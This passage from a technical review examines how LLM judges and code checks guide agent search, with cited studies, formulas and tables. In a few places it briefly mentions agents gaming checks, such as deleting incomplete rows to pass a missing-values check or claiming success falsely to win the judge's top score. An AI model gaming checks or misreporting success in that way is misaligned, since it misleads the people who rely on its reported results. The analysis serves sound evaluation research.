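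Checks of the final state can make the same mistake. Cao and colleagues describe a customer with a family emergency who asked an agent to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel. The agent rightly refused and offered a new flight at the correct price, which the customer accepted. The simulated conversation ended before the agent could book the flight, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. If the agent had booked it, the run would have counted as a failure, because the task's designers had assumed that the database should stay unchanged.

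## How accurate must a judge be before search pays?

A judge that makes the mistakes described so far can still be useful to a search, as long as the search does better than a program that uses the same judge but needs less compute. That program is usually best-of-N selection, also called re-ranking, as in the best-of-8 test on AgentProcessBench.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared the two while controlling how often the judge was wrong. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 1 by comparing its result with the correct one, then replaced a random share of the scores, changing s to 1 − s. At an accuracy of 0.9, they changed one score in ten.

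When the judge's accuracy was 0.8 or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking on all three datasets. At 0.9, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform re-ranking. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because it completed many unfinished programs to score them.

Tree search is so sensitive to errors partly because this version gave each step the highest score among its completions. Suppose a bad step leads to five wrong programs that should each score 0. If even one of those scores is inverted, the step looks perfect. The chance of this is 67% at a judge accuracy of 0.8 (1 − 0.8⁵) and 41% at 0.9.

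### Why 90% is not a general threshold

Chen and colleagues also tested real judges. They measured accuracy on pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, as the share of pairs in which the judge scored the correct program higher. The table shows results for 400 questions from Spider, a set of database tasks. CodeLlama-13B answered 62.3% of them correctly without a judge.

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Re-ranking | Tree search |
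|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reading the program | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, also seeing the program's output | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, also seeing the output | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 90% accuracy, yet tree search still didn't beat re-ranking. So even within one study, the accuracy threshold found with random errors didn't hold for a real judge's errors. A real judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs, and a search keeps producing programs that weren't in the fixed test of pairs.

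The accuracy a judge needs also depends on the agent. On Bird, a harder set of database tasks, tree search succeeded only slightly more often than re-ranking even with a perfect judge (29.3% against 27.0%). A judge can't help much if the agent rarely proposes a good step. Search helps more when good steps are common but complete attempts usually fail, as can happen on long tasks. For example, Tang and colleagues' Agent Alpha beat a system that made three separate attempts at each desktop task, although search wasn't the only difference between the two systems.

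A judge's accuracy across many tasks can also overstate how well it chooses between answers to the same task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had an August 2025 version of GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help to choose between answers to one prompt. Selecting answers by GPT-5's score gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of pairs were tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21%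 to 61%.

### Why more search can make a weak judge worse

The highest of many scores is often too high. If ten candidates are equally good and the judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is too high by about 0.15 on average. With 100 candidates, this rises to about 0.25.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates that differ in quality. Let s be the standard deviation of their true values and e that of the errors. If the errors are independent, the result simplifies to

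real advantage of the winner = κ·s² / √(s² + e²)

overrating of the winner = κ·e² / √(s² + e²)

The real advantage is measured against the average candidate. κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. The table uses e = 0.1 and K = 10, which gives κ = 1.54.

| Spread of true values (s) | Real advantage | Overrating |
|---|---|---|
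| 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

In this model, extra candidates never make the choice worse, because κ increases the chosen candidate's real advantage as well as its overrating. The harm comes from trusting the winning score. If every page is really worth 0.5 and the search stops at the first score above 0.75, the chance of a false stop is 6% after ten pages and 46% after 100.

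Adding candidates makes the final choice worse if the highest scores tend to go to bad candidates. Suppose 1% of runs end in a false claim of success that gets the judge's highest score. The chance of having at least one such run is 5% with five candidates and 63% with 100. More generally, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that as the number of candidates grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores.

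Hu and Tang measured how much scores were inflated in programs that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small test set. With Qwen2.5 models, the final test-set score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on separate questions when the test set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The scoring errors came from the small number of questions rather than from a language-model judge, but keeping the higher-scoring version favors overrated ones in the same way with either kind of error.

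Small scoring errors matter because competing runs often have similar scores. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored 180 runs of terminal tasks. Every task had both successful and failed runs, but all the scores lay between 0.346 and 0.625, and 139 of them were between 0.45 and 0.55.

### Discarding the right path

A search can also go wrong before any attempt is finished, by dropping every path that could have succeeded. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent attempts, using 7-billion-parameter models. It used two kinds of judge, one that estimated the chance of a correct final answer and another that assessed whether each step was correct. A problem counted as solved if at least one finished solution was right.

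On the school problems in GSM8K, a search guided by the second kind of judge solved over 20 percentage points more problems than independent attempts when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions the search had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points worse. On the harder MATH problems, independent attempts overtook searches guided by the first kind of judge at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Comparing the methods by number of finished solutions even favoured the search, because it generated eight candidates at each step for every path it kept and so used far more computation per solution.

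In 77% to 89% of the problems that searches with the first judge failed to solve, the judge at some step ranked a path too low to be kept, even though it could still have led to the right answer. These errors were most common when few good paths were available, which is also when search is most needed. Choosing paths partly at random, with better odds for higher scores, improved selection by 1.6 to 11.8 points.

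These results assume that someone can pick out the correct solution at the end. Otherwise, 32 independent attempts may contain a right answer that the user never gets. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports this problem for agents in four domains. With more attempts, at least one was more likely to be correct, but the models often failed to select it. Giving agents feedback from GPT-5 raised their performance, but performance still levelled off or fell as they kept working.

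A better judge can make extra attempts worthwhile. In *SWE-World* (2026), one agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single run. When a judge that first predicted a detailed test report chose among eight runs, the success rate rose to 68.2%. With two other trained judges, it rose only to 59.4% and 59.6%.

The search rule can also lower accuracy. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) describes a search whose accuracy on GSM8K and the Game of 24 fell when the search budget grew past a moderate size. Changing how the program chose branches avoided the drop.

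### Checks in code

Some of a judge's mistakes are easy to catch without a model. Chen and colleagues examined 50 of CodeLlama-13B's wrong comparisons on Bird, and in 25 of them the model had preferred a query that didn't run. Giving such queries a score of 0 raised its accuracy on pairs from 49.4% to 78.8%. Also showing the model the queries' output added less than a percentage point.

*ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) compared model scores with code checks on much longer tasks. An agent used a set of 61 tools to enter data-science contests from the website Kaggle, which can take more than 20 tool calls. In Language Agent Tree Search, a model scored the agent's progress. In another search, code rewarded the agent for completing each of ten stages, such as loading the data, removing missing values and fitting a prediction model. The agent got each reward only once,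 and only if it had completed the earlier stages.

The table shows medians over six contests. GPT-4.1-mini is the agent and, in Language Agent Tree Search, also the judge. The percentile is the agent's position on the public leaderboard, and higher is better.

| Method | Valid runs | Leaderboard percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no search | 35% | 0 |
| Language Agent Tree Search | 35% | 0 |
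| Search with code checks for a fitted model or final file only | 10% | 0 |
| Search with code checks for ten stages | 70% | 18.3 |
| A separate search for each stage | 65% | 20.8 |

In a cost comparison, Language Agent Tree Search was 3.5 times as expensive as the last two methods. Chittepu and colleagues attribute its failure to inconsistent scores on long records. But the searches with code checks also gave the agent a written explanation when a stage failed, so the scores may not account for the whole difference. The last method also showed the agent only the tools relevant to the current stage. Without this restriction, its median percentile over five contests fell from 21.1 to 0.

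The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because both searches used code checks and written explanations. Rewarding intermediate stages raised the share of valid runs from 10% to 70%. A reliable check is of little use to a search if nearly every branch fails before reaching it. An agent that wrote and corrected its own code did better than all five methods, including the best search over tools.

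Planning problems allow stricter checks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) presents 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to hospital beds. The agents saw a description of each task but not the formal model of what every action requires and changes. Software used that model to check every action and the final result.

One of the methods they tested was a version of Tree of Thoughts in which each model scored its own unfinished plans from 0 to 10. The table compares its results on the 40 solvable tasks with those from asking for a plan directly.

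| Model | Direct request | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 17.5% |

Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and with 40 tasks a difference had to be at least 25 points to reach significance. All four models are old and don't use long reasoning, so the results may not apply to current models.

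Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of plans contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. These plans made up 89% of the failures. The formal model could have rejected such actions during the search, but the researchers used it only to grade finished plans. A language-model critic was a poor substitute for this formal check. When agents carried out their actions one at a time, impossible actions ended 67% of runs without a critic and 66% with one, while the share of runs that exhausted their budget rose from 0.6% without a critic to 15% with one.

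Code can check a requirement that someone can state precisely. *CORE* (2026) lists checks of arithmetic, algebraic substitutions, program syntax and the rules of the Game of 24. When its program can't interpret an algebraic step, the check returns "unknown". In the kettle task, code with access to the shop's data could check the price, the rating and the wish list. A check for whether the kettle would make a good gift would be much harder to write.

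A check also covers only what its author thought to include. An agent can pass a check for missing values by deleting every incomplete row, even if that loses useful data. A formal plan can meet the written goal even though the user wanted something else. Tests for programs also have gaps, and wrong programs from stronger models pass them more often. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's, using a larger set of tests to determine which programs were wrong.

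### Using scores only to allocate attempts

When no check covers the intermediate steps, a program can still limit what a judge's score decides. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a method for training software agents. Each task begins with four runs. Every 13 turns, a judge or process reward model scores the unfinished runs from 0 to 1. The program starts two continuations from each of the most promising runs, lets most others continue and stops any that score more than 0.5 below the median. The training reward still comes from the final outcome.

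Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to a run in which the agent has edited the wrong file. The program wastes computation on two continuations, but both fail the tests and earn no reward, so training doesn't encourage the edit. If the judge's score were the reward, the agent would learn to make more edits like this one.

A score that is too low can do more damage, because the program may stop a run that would have succeeded. It keeps stopped runs as examples of failure, so training may then discourage good actions. The wide margin makes this less likely, since a score can be more than 0.5 below the median only when the median is above 0.5. With a Qwen2.5-Coder-7B judge, keeping the stopped runs still raised the success rate from 23.4% to 26.0%.

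Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent and tested it on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| How the program allocated runs in training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 22.2% |
| Branching at random | 24.8% |
| Branching by the judge's scores | 26.0% |
| Branching by a process reward model's scores | 27.2% |

About half or more of the improvement came from branching itself. The judge's advantage over random branching is six tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The design limits the harm from wrong scores, but these results are weak evidence that the judge's scores helped.

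### How to spend 60 model calls

Suppose a program has 60 model calls for the kettle task. Each attempt takes nine calls and has an independent 30% chance of success, and each judgement takes one call. The judge accepts 80% of successful attempts and 30% of failed ones. The program picks at random among the accepted attempts and fails if there are none. Iyengar gives the chance that it submits a successful attempt:

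success = (a/s)·[1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

N is the number of attempts, a is the probability that an attempt succeeds and the judge accepts it, and s is the probability that the judge accepts an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Here a is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and s is 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. The success rate therefore cannot exceed 0.24 / 0.45, or 53%, however many attempts the agent makes.

The program could instead take a majority vote of three judgements per attempt, or use six calls to write a code check, which then needs no further calls. The table includes a good check and a poor one. Both accept 95% of successful attempts, but the good check accepts 5% of failed attempts and the poor one accepts 50%. The poor check might confirm only that some kettle is on the wish list.

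| Use of the calls | Attempts with 60 calls | Success with 60 calls | Success with 120 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement per attempt | 6 | 52% | 53% |
| Three judgements, independent errors | 5 | 60% | 64% |
| Three judgements, always identical | 5 | 51% | 53% |
| Good code check | 6 | 80% | 88% |
| Poor code check | 6 | 45% | 45% |

With one judgement per attempt, doubling the budget adds barely a point, because six attempts already come close to the ceiling. Extra judgements raise the ceiling only if their errors differ. Iyengar found both cases in real data from eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one brought almost no gain on MATH500 mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA science questions, it added 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 with 64. Splitting the judgement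 into separate criteria may also help. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that separate criteria, repeated scoring and a finer scale improved selection among agent runs.

The table overstates the benefit of extra attempts if some tasks are much harder than others. Llama 3 8B solved 27% of MATH problems per attempt on average. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right 96% of the time, but the measured success rates imply only 61%.

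With a single attempt, it may be best not to use the judge. In the example, filtering one attempt lowers success from 30% to 24%, because the judge rejects some good work and there is no other attempt to use instead. Iyengar found the same effect in software runs, where filtering a single run with a language-model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

A program can also run the code check first and call the judge only for attempts that pass. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) recommends this order because it saves calls to the more expensive scorer. In the example, about two of the six attempts pass the good check, so the judge adds about two calls. However, if the judge can veto those attempts, success falls from 80% to 77%, assuming its errors are independent of the check's. If the program uses the judge only to choose among them, and submits one even when the judge rejects them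 all, success rises to 84%.
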